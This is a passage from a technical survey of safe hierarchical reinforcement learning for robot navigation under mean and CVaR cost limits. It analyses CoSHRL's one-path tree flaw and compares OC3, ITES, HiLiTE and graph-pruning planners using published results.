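Some runs will succeed by luck. If the tree first reaches the corridor through the long passage, it can cross the second strip at a total cost of 3 and store a valid route to the dock. Later, the branch through the short passage reaches the corridor and rewires the nodes there. The cost check covers the path to the node that changes parent, but not the nodes beyond it. A corridor node's cost rises from 0 to 4, which is allowed, but the cost of its descendants past the second strip rises from 3 to 7, which is over the limit. The algorithm neither removes these descendants nor finds them new parents. All further hops from them fail the check, so the search can no longer improve the route it found.

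The stored route is still safe if the program saved it as a list of waypoints, because the full route passed the check when the search stored it and later changes to the tree don't affect it. *Conditioning Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning on Flexible Constraints* (Lu, Varakantham and Sinha, 2023) gives an earlier version of the algorithm that returns the tree instead of the best stored path. Tracing the parents back from the dock in that tree could produce the route with a cost of 7. In the later version, the weakness may leave the robot with a needlessly long route or none at all, but never one with an estimated CVaR above $K$.

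The case also shows that the theorem is false as stated, unless the full proof relies on some further condition. The stated conditions don't exclude this building. The best route can keep clear of the walls, and nearby routes have almost the same length and a cost of about 3, well within the limit. Under the theorem, the search should converge to the 26-step route with probability 1, but some runs will never reach the dock, and those that do will stop improving too early.

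A cost limit removes a property that RRT* depends on, called optimal substructure. In an ordinary shortest-path problem, every part of a shortest path is also a shortest path between its two ends. This makes it safe to replace a node's path with a shorter one. The proof for RRT* also relies on this property. It only needs to find a good chain of samples, because the tree's path is then at least as short as that chain. Under a cost limit, a shorter path may have a higher cost, so it isn't always a good replacement.

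The same failure occurs with a limit on mean cost, because nothing in the example depends on the tail. It would also occur in SORB if someone added the same check to Dijkstra's algorithm, which also keeps one path per node. The failure matters most when a later cost is unavoidable. If the second strip had a detour, the search could still find a valid route through the short passage, though it might be longer than necessary.

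### Keeping several paths per node

Constrained shortest-path algorithms usually solve this problem by keeping several (length, cost) pairs at each node. The search discards a path only if another path to the same node is at least as short and has no higher cost. In the example, a corridor node keeps both (10, 4) and (16, 0), since neither is better in both respects. After the second strip, these become (20, 7) and (26, 3) at the dock. The first exceeds the limit, so the second is the correct answer.

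The same rule makes rewiring safe. If a new path replaces an old one only when it is neither longer nor riskier, no descendant's path becomes longer or riskier either. A simpler fix would be to forbid any rewiring that pushes a descendant over the limit. This would protect routes the search has already found, but it wouldn't help when the search first reaches the corridor through the short passage, because the corridor nodes would then have to switch to a longer path.

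If costs are whole numbers, a node needs at most $K+1$ pairs, one for each cost from 0 to $K$. That is 6 pairs under a limit of 5 and 26 under a limit of 25. This is equivalent to including the running cost in the state, but only at waypoints. With arbitrary costs, the number of pairs can grow exponentially with the number of hops, and the constrained shortest-path problem is NP-hard. Rounding costs to a grid limits the number of pairs.

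A planner can avoid keeping several pairs by giving cost a weight, like the Lagrange multiplier in training, and minimising length plus weight times cost. At a weight of 2 steps per unit of cost, the short passage counts as $10 + 2 \times 4 = 18$ and the long one as 16, so the tree correctly takes the long one. But this method can miss the best route. A third passage with 15 steps and a cost of 2 would lead to the dock in 25 steps at a total cost of exactly 5, making it the best choice. It beats the short passage only if the weight is above 2.5, and the long passage only if the weight is below 0.5, so no weight selects it.

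Random costs make paths harder to compare, because a path's CVaR is not enough to rank it. Suppose one path to a node costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another of the same length always costs 9. At $\alpha = 0.1$, their CVaRs are 10 and 9, so the second looks safer. Now add a hop that independently costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The first path's CVaR rises only to 11, because the two bad events rarely happen together, but the second path's rises to 19. A search that kept only the path with the lower CVaR at the node would therefore discard the path that is safer after the hop.

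This example is also relevant to planners that minimise tail risk instead of limiting it. Enwerem, Noorani and colleagues (2024) propose one based on RRT* that selects nodes along path segments with the lowest CVaR. They cite optimal substructure as part of their motivation, but that property fails for the CVaR of a total cost in this example, since the best path to the final node doesn't contain the best path to the node before it.

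When costs are random, the search can safely discard a path if another is at least as short and, for every cost level $k$, is no more likely to exceed $k$. Adding the same independent hop to both paths preserves this ordering, so the better path still has an equal or lower CVaR at every $\alpha$. In the example, the path that always costs 9 is more likely than the other path to exceed 5 but less likely to exceed 9, so the search keeps both. Few paths are better at every cost level, so each node may have to keep many more paths than it would with fixed costs.

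## What waypoint search achieved in tests

Lu and colleagues tested CoSHRL mainly in a simulated maze of rooms, where a point-shaped robot has to drive from one room to another. Their results, published in 2024, come from 100 runs per setting. A typical run takes only about 50 steps, compared with 1,000 in a Safety-Gymnasium episode, but the walls make the task hard because driving straight towards the goal often leads into a corner.

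The first map had walls but no hazards. The goal was 21 to 62 units from the start, and the robot had 40 to 100 steps to get there. CoSHRL reached the goal in every run. SORB, the planner that searches a graph of stored states, succeeded less often as the distance grew, and its paths were longer than CoSHRL's. Both had about the same resources, with 1,000 nodes for SORB and 1,000 rounds of sampling for CoSHRL.

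### Hazards with a fixed cost

The second map had two hazards, one in the bottom-left room and one in the top-left room. The robot started somewhere in the bottom-left room and had to reach a point in the top-right room. Each step in a hazard cost 1, and the robot could avoid hazards by taking a longer route. Lu and colleagues set limits of 4, 7 and 10, using the same trained lower level for all three.

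CoSHRL reached the goal in nearly all runs. It exceeded the limit in 4% of runs at $K = 4$ and in 6% at $K = 7$ and $K = 10$. Lu and colleagues' example paths go further into the hazard when the limit is higher.

The costs on this map involve no chance, so the runs that exceeded the limit did so either because the cost network underestimated the cost of a hop or because the robot strayed from the planned route. Lu and colleagues suggest that the error in the predicted cost may grow with the distance driven inside a hazard, but with 100 runs per limit, the rise from 4% to 6% is too small to confirm this.

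The search keeps only one path per node, which causes failures when a later cost is unavoidable. This did no visible harm on this map because the robot could drive around the second hazard.

### Hazards with a random cost

The tail limit matters only when costs vary, so in the next test, each step in a hazard cost 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The planner applied a limit of 10 to CVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$, 0.5 or 0.1. The table shows the costs the robots incurred.

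| Planner | Mean cost | CVaR at 0.9 | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.1 | Path length | Runs over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 7.90 | 8.47 | 10.20 | 14.67 | 47.83 | 16% |
| CoSHRL, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 6.68 | 7.31 | 9.20 | 13.22 | 48.58 | 11% |
| CoSHRL, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 6.47 | 7.06 | 8.86 | 12.11 | 48.60 | 7% |
| SORB, no limit | 8.06 | 8.97 | 11.54 | 15.14 | 52.98 | 30.5% |

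(A share of 30.5% is impossible with 100 runs, so SORB's row probably leaves out the runs that failed to reach the goal.)

CoSHRL met the limit at both $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The test at $\alpha = 0.9$ is weak because SORB, which ignores cost, also met the limit. At $\alpha = 0.5$, SORB exceeded the limit with a CVaR of 11.54, while CoSHRL stayed within it at 9.20.

At $\alpha = 0.1$, CoSHRL exceeded the limit, with a measured CVaR of 12.11. This is the average of ten runs, with a standard error of very roughly 0.6, so the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. Lu and colleagues blame the cost network's fixed set of bins, which only approximates a long tail.

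On average, the robots spent more steps in hazards than a correct plan allows. Six steps in a hazard have a CVaR of 9.5 at $\alpha = 0.1$, and seven have a CVaR of 10.7, so a correct plan can include at most six. Each hazard step costs 1 on average, so the mean cost of 6.47 implies about six and a half steps per run. The ten most expensive runs averaged 12.11, and six steps can cost at most 12, so some robots must have spent at least seven steps in the hazards.

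Coarse bins could have caused this by leading the search to accept routes it should have rejected. They are probably not the whole explanation, because CoSHRL also exceeded the limit in some of the fixed-cost runs, where there was no tail to estimate incorrectly.

Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.1 reduced the average cost of the worst tenth of runs by 17%, from 14.67 to 12.11, and lengthened the path by only 1.6%, from 47.83 steps to 48.60. Mean cost fell by 1.43, which accounts for more than half of that reduction. This is expected when cost is a sum over hazard steps, since removing one lowers both the mean and the tail. The path grew so little because in this maze the way around a hazard is hardly longer than the way through it. In a building where the only dry route is twice as long, the same change in $\alpha$ could lengthen the path much more.

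### A maze seen through images

Lu and colleagues also tested CoSHRL in a maze built on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees images instead of its coordinates. In the example run they show, the limit was 0, so even one step in the hazard would have violated it. The planner found a list of waypoints that met this limit, and the agent followed them safely to the goal. One successful run can't show how often the agent would exceed such a limit.

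### What the baselines can and can't show

CoSHRL had four competitors. WCSAC and SAC-Lagrangian have a cost limit but are flat, and they reached the goal in almost none of the runs with fixed costs, so Lu and colleagues left them out of the later tests. SORB and a plain goal-conditioned agent have no cost limit. SORB usually reached the goal but drove straight through the hazards, while the goal-conditioned agent got stuck in corners and succeeded in fewer than 20% of runs.

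No competitor could both reach the goal and respect a limit. The comparison with flat agents tests navigation, because a robot that never reaches the goal provides no evidence of how well its method controls tail risk on a completed crossing. The comparison with SORB shows, as expected, that a planner with a limit incurs less cost than one without. The two planners also differ in more than the limit, since SORB's paths were about four steps longer even though it ignores cost. A more informative competitor would have been SORB with a cost check added to its graph search, or CoSHRL with a limit on mean cost. CoSHRL with $\alpha = 0.9$ comes close to having a mean-cost limit, so the table's three CoSHRL rows are the best evidence of what the tail limit itself contributes.

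*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) reports the same failure of flat agents in a different maze, where a simulated four-legged robot had to get around a C-shaped wall. Each step too close to a wall added a cost of 1, and the limit on mean cost was 25. Three flat safe methods never reached the goal, and their mean costs of 7 to 19 were within the limit mostly because the robot stayed where it was. Two other flat safe methods reached the goal in 13% and 20% of runs.

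This failure comes partly from the reward in that maze, which depends on the straight-line distance to the goal. A robot loses reward when it backs away from the wall to go around it. One flat agent, which received easier intermediate goals whenever it failed, reached the goal in 38% of runs, though with a mean cost of 84. Better exploration can therefore close some of the gap without a planner.

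The hazards in CoSHRL's maze were also few, and they stayed in the same places during training and testing, so the cost network could learn where they were. Tetteh and Fleming's flat agents faced a new layout in every episode, often with many more hazards, and their worst episodes reached such high costs under those conditions. CoSHRL hasn't been tested this way. Its cost network would have to estimate the cost of hops past hazards that weren't in its training data, and any hop whose cost it underestimated could end up in the plan.

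### Removing risky hops from a graph

A year later, Feng, Parimi and Williams at MIT combined planning with a lower level that is also trained to avoid cost. Their paper, *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), extended SORB in four steps.

1. Train a goal-conditioned policy to reach nearby goals quickly, along with one critic for distance and one for cost.
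2. Fine-tune this policy with a Lagrange multiplier on cost. The result is a more careful policy that still aims for the goal.
3. Build a graph from stored states. Remove every hop whose predicted distance or predicted cost exceeds a cutoff.
4. Find the shortest remaining path and let the careful policy follow its waypoints.

Training needs pairs of start and goal states that are a useful distance apart. SORB chose these pairs using the states' true positions, which a robot that sees only images doesn't have. Feng and colleagues instead draw many random pairs, use the critics to predict the distance or cost of each, and train on the pairs whose predicted values are closest to a chosen target. The selection gets better as the critics improve.

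The cost limit in the second step is soft. Feng and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune, because a limit on a whole task makes little sense for a policy that receives a different goal each time. When they set it too low, the policy prioritized avoiding cost over reaching its goals.

The cutoff in the third step applies to each hop, so it doesn't limit the total cost of the route. With a cutoff of 2, a route of ten hops that cost 1.9 each would pass with a total of 19, while a route with one hop of 2.1 and no other cost would fail. The cost critic learns a whole distribution, with bins like CoSHRL's, but the planner uses only its mean, so the method sets no limit on tail risk either.

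For several robots, the planner uses conflict-based search, which first plans each robot's route separately. If two robots would occupy the same node at the same time, the planner creates two versions of the problem, each barring a different robot from that node at that time, and replans the barred robot's route. It continues from the version whose routes have the lowest total until no conflicts remain. The robots share one trained policy and one graph, so adding a robot requires no new training.

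### How much the cost fell

The tests used both a flat map with an obstacle in the middle, and four simulated indoor scenes in which the robot sees only small images of its surroundings. Cost rises from 0 to 2 per step as a robot gets closer to an obstacle. Each setting had 50 problems, in three grades of difficulty. The table gives the average cost for a single robot. The visual rows are averages over the four indoor scenes.

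| Task | Fast policy alone | Fast policy with SORB | Careful policy alone | Careful policy with pruned graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat map, easy | 0.46 | 1.38 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Flat map, medium | 1.58 | 2.30 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Flat map, hard | 3.98 | 4.05 | 4.19 | 3.09 |
| Visual, easy | 2.03 | 1.93 | 1.68 | 1.20 |
| Visual, medium | 4.37 | 4.59 | 3.95 | 2.49 |
| Visual, hard | 14.63 | 13.66 | 10.09 | 8.66 |

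On the flat map, planning reduced cost only for the hard problems. In the visual scenes, careful driving and planning both reduced it. On the hard problems there, careful driving cut the average cost by 4.54 and the pruned graph cut it by another 1.43. On the medium problems, careful driving cut it by 0.42 and the pruned graph by another 1.46. CoSHRL relies on its planner alone for safety, so it would miss the reduction from careful driving.

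These tasks were much easier to complete than CoSHRL's maze. Even without a planner, the fast policy reached the goal in at least 96% of the single-robot problems. The results therefore show that planning can lower the cost of trips the robot could already complete, whereas in the maze the robot needed a planner to reach the goal.

Feng's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, reports risk reductions of up to 74.2% in the flat map and up to 49.3% in the visual scenes. Both figures are for problems with ten robots and are relative to a version of SORB that uses conflict-based search but does not account for cost. The 74.2% reduction came on easy problems, where cost fell from 8.69 to 2.24. The 49.3% reduction came on hard problems in one indoor scene, where cost fell from 27.37 to 13.87 and the success rate rose from 62% to 92%. Reductions in the visual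 scenes were usually smaller, with a median of 23% and a range of 15% to 49% across all twelve combinations of scene and difficulty with ten robots.

The costs reported for several robots seem to be those of the worst-off robot rather than sums. On hard problems on the flat map, SORB's cost was 4.05 with one robot, 10.77 with ten and 11.96 with twenty, whereas a sum over ten similar robots would be about 40. If so, the figures for ten robots give a rough idea of tail risk, since the worst of ten robots approximates the worst tenth of trips. They don't show whether any chosen tail limit would hold, because the planner had none to enforce.

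### Sharing a risk budget among robots

No one seems to have tested CoSHRL independently yet. Gorbov and colleagues found no other fully trainable method that combined safety with a hierarchy, so they built their own for comparison. Lu's doctoral dissertation names planning for several agents under shared risk constraints as a natural next step. Parimi and Williams (2025) built such a planner in *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation*, but started from the pruned graph rather than CoSHRL.

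They keep the risky hops in the graph and instead limit the total predicted risk of all the robots' routes to a shared budget $\Delta$. Each robot gets a share of the budget and looks for the shortest path whose risk fits within that share. The search keeps several paths at each node, which avoids the failure that can occur with CoSHRL's one-path tree.

Each robot starts with an equal share of the risk budget $\Delta$. When a robot can't find a path within its share, the planner redistributes the budget in one of two ways. The simpler method gives that robot the smallest share that would let it reach its goal and takes the difference from robots with risk to spare. The other method puts a weight on risk, much like a Lagrange multiplier. Each robot tries a few shares close to its current one and chooses the path with the lowest sum of length and weighted risk. If the total risk exceeds $\Delta$,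 the planner raises the weight. Otherwise, it lowers the weight so that robots can use the remaining budget to take shorter routes.

Parimi and Williams ran 1,500 problems with five or ten robots. For each problem, they tested five risk budgets across the range from the lowest total risk their planner could find to the total risk of the shortest routes. Both methods nearly always succeeded except at the tightest budget, where the simple method's success rate dropped to 74% on the flat map and 76% in the visual scenes, and the pricing method succeeded more often. With looser budgets, the robots took shorter, riskier routes, and the pricing method made better use of the extra risk.

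Fixed equal shares had a success rate of zero at every budget, even the loosest, which was large enough in total for every robot to take its shortest route. A robot that starts beside an obstacle may need far more than a tenth of the total, and with a fixed share it can't use what the other robots leave over. Fixed shares waste part of the limit in the same way when it is divided among the subtasks of one crossing.

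The budget applies to a sum of average risks, so each hop needs only one number, its average risk. A tail limit would also depend on how often several robots' trips go badly in the same run. Neither way of redistributing the budget is guaranteed to find a valid plan when one exists. As with CoSHRL, the limit applies to predicted costs, so the robots can exceed $\Delta$ even when their plan meets it.

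## Learning both levels under a cost limit

CoSHRL and the graph planners search for a route with a lower level that is already trained. An upper level can instead learn by trial and error which subgoals or skills to choose. This removes the search, but two policies that are still learning then have to share one limit. In the most direct design, the upper level gives the lower level a subgoal and a share of the limit, such as "reach the doorway at a cost of at most 4". The upper level has to learn which shares to give, and the lower level has to perform well at any share it might receive.

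Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, give three reasons why learning both levels under a cost limit is hard. First, cost is usually continuous, so there are infinitely many combinations of subgoal and share of the limit. Even with whole-number shares from 0 to 25, 50 subgoals give 1,300 combinations in every state. Second, a lower level that earns reward for being close to its subgoal may stop short of it. If the subgoal is a doorway beyond a slippery patch and the share is 0, the lower level can stay within its limit by waiting at the edge of the patch, and it gives up only a little reward. Third, it is not obvious how to split the overall limit without making the shares too strict or too loose. A tail limit makes the split harder still, because the tail costs of the subtasks don't add up to the tail cost of the episode.

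Learning both levels at once adds a difficulty. Early in training, a hop to the doorway may have a cost of 8 because the robot drives badly. The upper level then learns to avoid the doorway, so it may not learn that the same hop has a cost of 1 after more practice.

### One penalty for the whole agent

OC3 (option critic with CVaR constraint), an early method by Hiraoka and colleagues, does not divide the limit into shares. An OC3 agent has several skills, each with its own policy and stopping rule, and an upper level that picks the next skill whenever one stops. OC3 trains all of these parts with one CVaR Lagrangian, the same kind that Chow and colleagues use for a flat policy. The limit applies to the loss, which is the negative of the episode's discounted reward, rather than to a separate safety cost.

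Every part of the agent sees a shared variable $x$, the room left before the loss passes the threshold $\nu$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. If $c_t$ is the loss at step $t$, then

$$x_0 = \nu, \qquad x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ only converts the remainder into the units of the next step. With $\nu = 50$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a first loss of 10, $x$ falls from 50 to about 40.4. When the episode ends, the agent receives an extra penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(0,-x)$. A unit of loss therefore counts once while $x$ is positive and $1+\lambda/\alpha$ times after that, which is 6 times for $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$.

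Each part then learns to lower the same total. The upper level picks a skill less often if the expected total after choosing it is high, and each skill shifts towards actions with a lower expected total. The stopping rule becomes more likely to end a skill in states where continuing it has a higher expected total than choosing again. If one skill loses more than usual, $x$ drops, and the next skill can act more carefully because it receives the lower value as input. The agent doesn't have to decide in advance how much each skill may lose.

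The tail in OC3 also covers uncertainty about the robot. Hiraoka and colleagues wanted skills learned in a simulator to work on a robot whose weight and grip are not known exactly, so the simulator randomly draws values such as torso mass, ground friction and joint damping. The worst tenth of episodes then includes those that went badly because the robot was heavy or the floor was slippery, as well as those that went badly by chance.

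The proofs assume that the simulator draws these values anew in every state and at every step, whereas in the tests it draws them at random when an episode starts and apparently keeps them. Suppose a heavy torso has a probability of 0.1 and adds a loss of 1 per step over 100 steps. If the simulator redraws the torso at every step, the extra loss averages 10 and its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 15. If the torso stays the same all episode, the mean is still 10 but the CVaR is 100. OC3 computes its penalty from whole sampled episodes, so its training data include the effect of values that persist, although the proofs don't cover this case. A planner that adds up independent hop costs would miss the effect. The OC3 algorithm as written also uses one step size for all its updates, whereas Chow and colleagues' convergence proof requires updates at different speeds.

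### OC3 on simulated robots

Hiraoka and colleagues tested OC3 on three simulated robots: a running half-cheetah, a two-legged walker, and a one-legged hopper that has to get past a block of ice. Each robot had two versions, one where its physical values followed a bell-shaped distribution and one where each value was ordinary with probability 0.9 and unusual with probability 0.1.

The three competitors used the same kind of skills but different objectives. One minimised the average loss, one minimised the loss for the worst physical values, and one trained only on the worst tenth of episodes. For each of the six settings, Hiraoka and colleagues set OC3's limit to the best CVaR that any competitor achieved at $\alpha = 0.1$. OC3 met this limit in 213 of 216 training runs. Its average loss was also lower than that of the two competitors that trained for bad cases.

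The hopper trained on average loss learned to run bent far forward, which gets it over the block on normal ground but makes it slip and fall when friction is low. With OC3, the hopper keeps its torso upright. It hops onto the block and slides across on normal ground, but stops in front of the block on slippery ground. Part of the improvement in the tail therefore comes from giving up the task when conditions are bad. That is sensible for a hopper that would otherwise fall, but a robot can meet a limit on reward by losing less without being safe.

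Some of the skills had recognisable functions. The half-cheetah learned one skill for running and another for steadying its body, and used the second mainly when its physical values were unusual.

All four methods used skills, so the tests show that a tail limit works in a hierarchical agent, but not that hierarchy makes the limit easier to meet. The natural comparison would have been a flat agent with the same CVaR Lagrangian, which is what OC3 becomes with a single skill. The tasks also mostly require keeping a steady gait, and flat agents were easier to keep within a tail limit on that kind of task.

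### Safe subgoals within reach

Gorbov and colleagues designed ITES (Imagine To Ensure Safety) for tasks in which the robot has to travel. ITES builds on HRAC, a hierarchical method without a cost limit. The upper level learns to choose subgoals, setting a new one every $k$ steps ($k = 20$ in the long tasks), and the lower level earns more reward the closer it is to the current subgoal. Both levels also learn to avoid cost.

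A subgoal is useful only if the lower level can reach it in about $k$ steps. Straight-line distance is a poor guide, since a point just behind a wall may take many steps to reach. HRAC therefore trains a network to place every state on a learned map, where states within $k$ steps of each other should lie less than 1 apart and all others at least 1.2 apart. The upper level receives a penalty $D(s,w)$ when a subgoal $w$ is more than 1 away from the current state $s$ on this map.

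ITES adds a cost model, a network that estimates the probability $p(w,s)$ that a subgoal is safe. ITES trains it on equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, because otherwise it could do well by predicting that every state is safe. Using a probability instead of a yes-or-no label also pushes subgoals away from the edge of a hazard. A point just outside the hazard may get a probability of 0.6 and one well clear of it 0.99, although both have zero cost.

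Safe subgoals weren't enough on their own. The upper level learned to pick safe points behind obstacles, which forced the lower level into long manoeuvres. ITES therefore includes a cost critic $Q_c(s,w,g)$, which predicts the cost from now until the end of the episode if the agent chooses $w$ on its way to the final goal $g$. With $Q$ for the predicted reward, the upper level minimises

$$-Q(s,w,g) + \beta_1 D(s,w) - \beta_2\, p(w,s) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,w,g).$$

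The designer chooses the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, while training adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ according to whether $Q_c$ is above or below the limit $K$.

The lower level can still pass through unsafe states on its way to a safe subgoal. To discourage this, ITES trains a world model, a set of eight networks that predict the next state from the current state and action.

1. Pick a random number $n$ between 1 and $k-1$.
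2. Starting from a state and its subgoal, let the lower level choose $n$ actions in a row, with the world model predicting the result of each.
3. Ask the cost model how likely the final imagined state is to be safe.
4. Change the policy to raise this probability as well as the reward for approaching the subgoal.

Checking one random step per update covers the whole stretch evenly over many updates. When Gorbov and colleagues instead added up the costs of all the imagined steps, training became less stable and the agent less safe. They attribute this to exploding gradients and to errors that build up in long predictions. Subgoals help by keeping the stretch short. With a flat agent and ten imagined steps on PointGoal1, costs were much higher, and imagining further ahead made the world model's predictions diverge.

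None of this protects the robot at the start of training. In the C-shaped maze, the cost model recognised only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states after 30,000 random steps, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become reliable.

### ITES in mazes and with a robot arm

Gorbov and colleagues tested ITES in the C-shaped maze where flat agents mostly failed to reach the goal, and in a W-shaped maze. Episodes in both mazes lasted up to 500 steps. In SafePusher, an arm with seven joints has 100 steps to push an object to a target, and each step the object spends in a hazardous area adds 1 to the cost. The table compares ITES with the most successful flat method on each task.

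| Task | Limit on mean cost | ITES: success | ITES: mean cost | Best flat method: success | Best flat method: mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 38% | 83.6 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 5% | 154 |
| SafePusher | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 5% | 54.7 |

The flat methods with lower costs than ITES rarely or never completed the task, and in the C-shaped maze their robots mostly stood still. ITES succeeded much less often in the W-shaped maze. The cost limit of 200 there was also loose, since it let the robot spend 40% of a full episode too close to a wall, and ITES used most of that time.

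To separate the effects of the hierarchy and the safety terms, Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with plain HRAC and with HRAC-LAG, a baseline they built by adding a Lagrange multiplier to HRAC's upper level. All three reached the goal in roughly nine out of ten episodes in the C-shaped maze, so the hierarchy alone was enough to get around the wall, and the safety terms lowered the cost on the way. ITES reduced cost violations by 42%, which Gorbov and colleagues contrast with HRAC-LAG's noisy cost estimates. On SafePusher, the safety terms also improved task success, which was 18% higher than with HRAC. Keeping the object out of the hazardous area seems to have helped guide the arm.

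They also removed the safety terms from one level at a time in the C-shaped maze. The upper level's safety terms lowered the cost substantially, and the lower level's lowered it further and made it less variable. With only the upper level protected, the robot sometimes incurred cost on the way to a safe subgoal. These results are relevant to tail risk, but the comparison shows the spread of average costs rather than the costs of the worst episodes.

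ITES had a smaller advantage on tasks where flat agents could already reach the goal. On PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 40, ITES earned a reward of 19.6 at a mean cost of 32.8, while FOCOPS earned 15.0 at a mean cost of 33.7. When the robot was rewarded only for reaching a goal, ITES earned 8.6 and FOCOPS earned 7.6, but FOCOPS had the lower cost.

In the mazes, the robot senses its own position and joints but not obstacles, so the cost model has to learn from experience where the walls are. As with CoSHRL's cost network, this works because the maze never changes. A new layout would need a new cost model, unless the robot could sense nearby hazards, as it can in PointGoal1.

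### What the ITES limit covers

In the journal version of their paper, Gorbov and colleagues state that mean episode costs stayed below the budgets, but they report no VaR or CVaR. With a mean of 15.2 in the C-shaped maze, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ could be anywhere from 15.2, if every episode costs the same, to 152, if the worst tenth of episodes incur all the cost. On PointGoal1, the lowest tail-to-mean ratio that Tetteh and Fleming measured was 2.3. If ITES had the same ratio there, its CVaR would be about 75, nearly twice the limit.

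The published numbers cast doubt on the claim that ITES met its mean limit of 25 in every run. Its cost in the C-shaped maze was 15.2 ± 17.3 over five training runs. Costs can't be negative, and five averages between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 can have a standard deviation of at most 13.6. If 17.3 is the standard deviation between runs, at least one run must have ended above the limit. If it is the spread between episodes, some episodes must have exceeded 25.

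The multiplier update also compares the wrong quantities. $Q_c$ predicts only the cost still to come, but ITES compares it with the full limit even after the robot has used part of that limit. WCSAC does the same. In ITES, this mismatch may also let the multiplier fall when it should rise. Suppose an episode costs 50 in total, spread evenly over 500 steps, so the upper level makes 25 decisions. The cost to come is high at the first decision and almost nothing at the last, and with ITES's discount it averages about 24. An update that averages over decisions from all parts of the episode would treat the agent as within a limit of 25, although its true cost is twice that.

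This may have done little harm in practice because much of the agent's incentive to avoid cost comes from terms that don't contain $K$. The weight $\beta_2$ on safe subgoals was 800 in the long tasks and 10 on PointGoal1, and the penalty on imagined steps also has a fixed weight. A mean cost of 15.2 under a limit of 25 may therefore reflect those weights more than the limit.

ITES handles discounting better than most flat agents. Its upper level applies a discount factor of 0.99 per decision rather than per step, so cost in the last stretch of a 500-step episode counts 79% as much as cost in the first.

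### Who enforces the limit

Other methods divide the work differently. Pankayaraj and Varakantham developed HiLiTE to address the difficulties they list. Schmoeller Roza, Rasheed and colleagues developed Safe HIRO in *Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez's survey describes HiSaRL, which relies on control theory. Gorbov's second method, SG-Safe, is for navigation with limited sensing.

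| Method | What the upper level does about cost | What the lower level does about cost | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Shares a tail penalty with the skills | Shares the same penalty | A simulator and the spread of its physical values |
| ITES | Picks safe subgoals and limits future mean cost | Avoids unsafe states in short imagined runs | A mapping from states to subgoals |
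| HiLiTE | Limits the mean cost of the whole episode | Reaches each subgoal at low cost | A list of subgoals |
| Safe HIRO | Picks subgoals that need few corrections | Replaces risky actions | A differentiable cost function |
| HiSaRL | Plans a safe path | Keeps the motion safe with a Lyapunov function | Usually a model of the motion |
| SG-Safe | Picks subgoals that aid exploration | Follows them under a cumulative limit | No full map |

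In HiLiTE, only the upper level knows the limit. The lower level earns a reward when it reaches its subgoal and pays a weighted penalty for cost on the way. There is no reward for merely getting close, so the robot can't profit from stopping short. The upper level works with three learned averages for each waypoint: the cost from the start up to and including the next hop, the cost from there to the end, again including the next hop, and the cost of the hop alone. It requires

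$$\text{cost so far} + \text{cost to come} - \text{cost of the hop} \le K .$$

The subtraction is needed because the first two averages both include the hop's cost. If those averages are 14 and 12 and the hop's cost is 4, the expected total is 14 + 12 − 4 = 22, which is within a limit of 25.

Unlike ITES, this takes past cost into account, but the first number is an average over all crossings that pass the waypoint, not the cost the robot has actually incurred. Suppose half of all crossings reach a doorway at no cost and the other half at a cost of 20. The average is 10, so under a limit of 25 the robot may incur another 15 after the doorway, whether it has incurred 0 or 20 so far. Half of the crossings then have a total cost of 15 and half a total of 35. The mean is 25, which meets the limit, but CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 35. To meet a tail limit, the agent would need its actual running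 cost as an input.

Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that samples from ordinary episodes are enough to learn the backward-looking average at the upper level, provided that the lower level always finishes in finite time and certain other conditions hold. Their guarantee that the agent stays within the limit holds only as far as the learned averages are correct, and these averages change whenever the lower level improves.

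HiLiTE was tested in small grid worlds with pits that each add 10 to the cost per visit. In a building with four rooms, the short route to the goal passes through many pits. With a cost limit of 30, HiLiTE learned a roundabout route and earned as much reward as a hierarchical agent without a limit, whereas two flat safe methods exceeded the limit. In another grid, the reward was 5,000 for fetching a key before going to the goal and 1,000 for going straight there. The flat methods stayed within limits of 60 and 90 but earned far less than HiLiTE, which came close to the reward of the hierarchical agent without a limit. In a continuous world with puddles and a limit of 20, both flat methods failed to reach the goal once they respected the limit.

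HiLiTE stayed well under the limits in the key grid, perhaps partly because its lower level weighs cost the same way on every hop, however much of the limit remains. Suppose a dry detour takes 20 steps and a slippery shortcut takes 5 steps at a cost of 3. Even when the remaining limit allows the shortcut, the upper level can't make the lower level take it and can only pick another subgoal. Lu and colleagues' CoSHRL has the opposite restriction, since its lower level always takes the shortest path and the upper level can't make it take a safer one.

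Safe HIRO enforces safety in the lower level. A safety layer predicts the cost one step ahead and replaces an action that looks risky with a safe one. The upper level gets a higher reward when the safety layer intervenes less, so it learns to set safer subgoals. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out that a layer that looks only one step ahead can do little about constraints over a long horizon, and that its protection depends on the accuracy of the predicted cost. For the charging robot, such a layer can keep the wheels off a slippery patch, but it cannot ration 25 slippery steps over a crossing.

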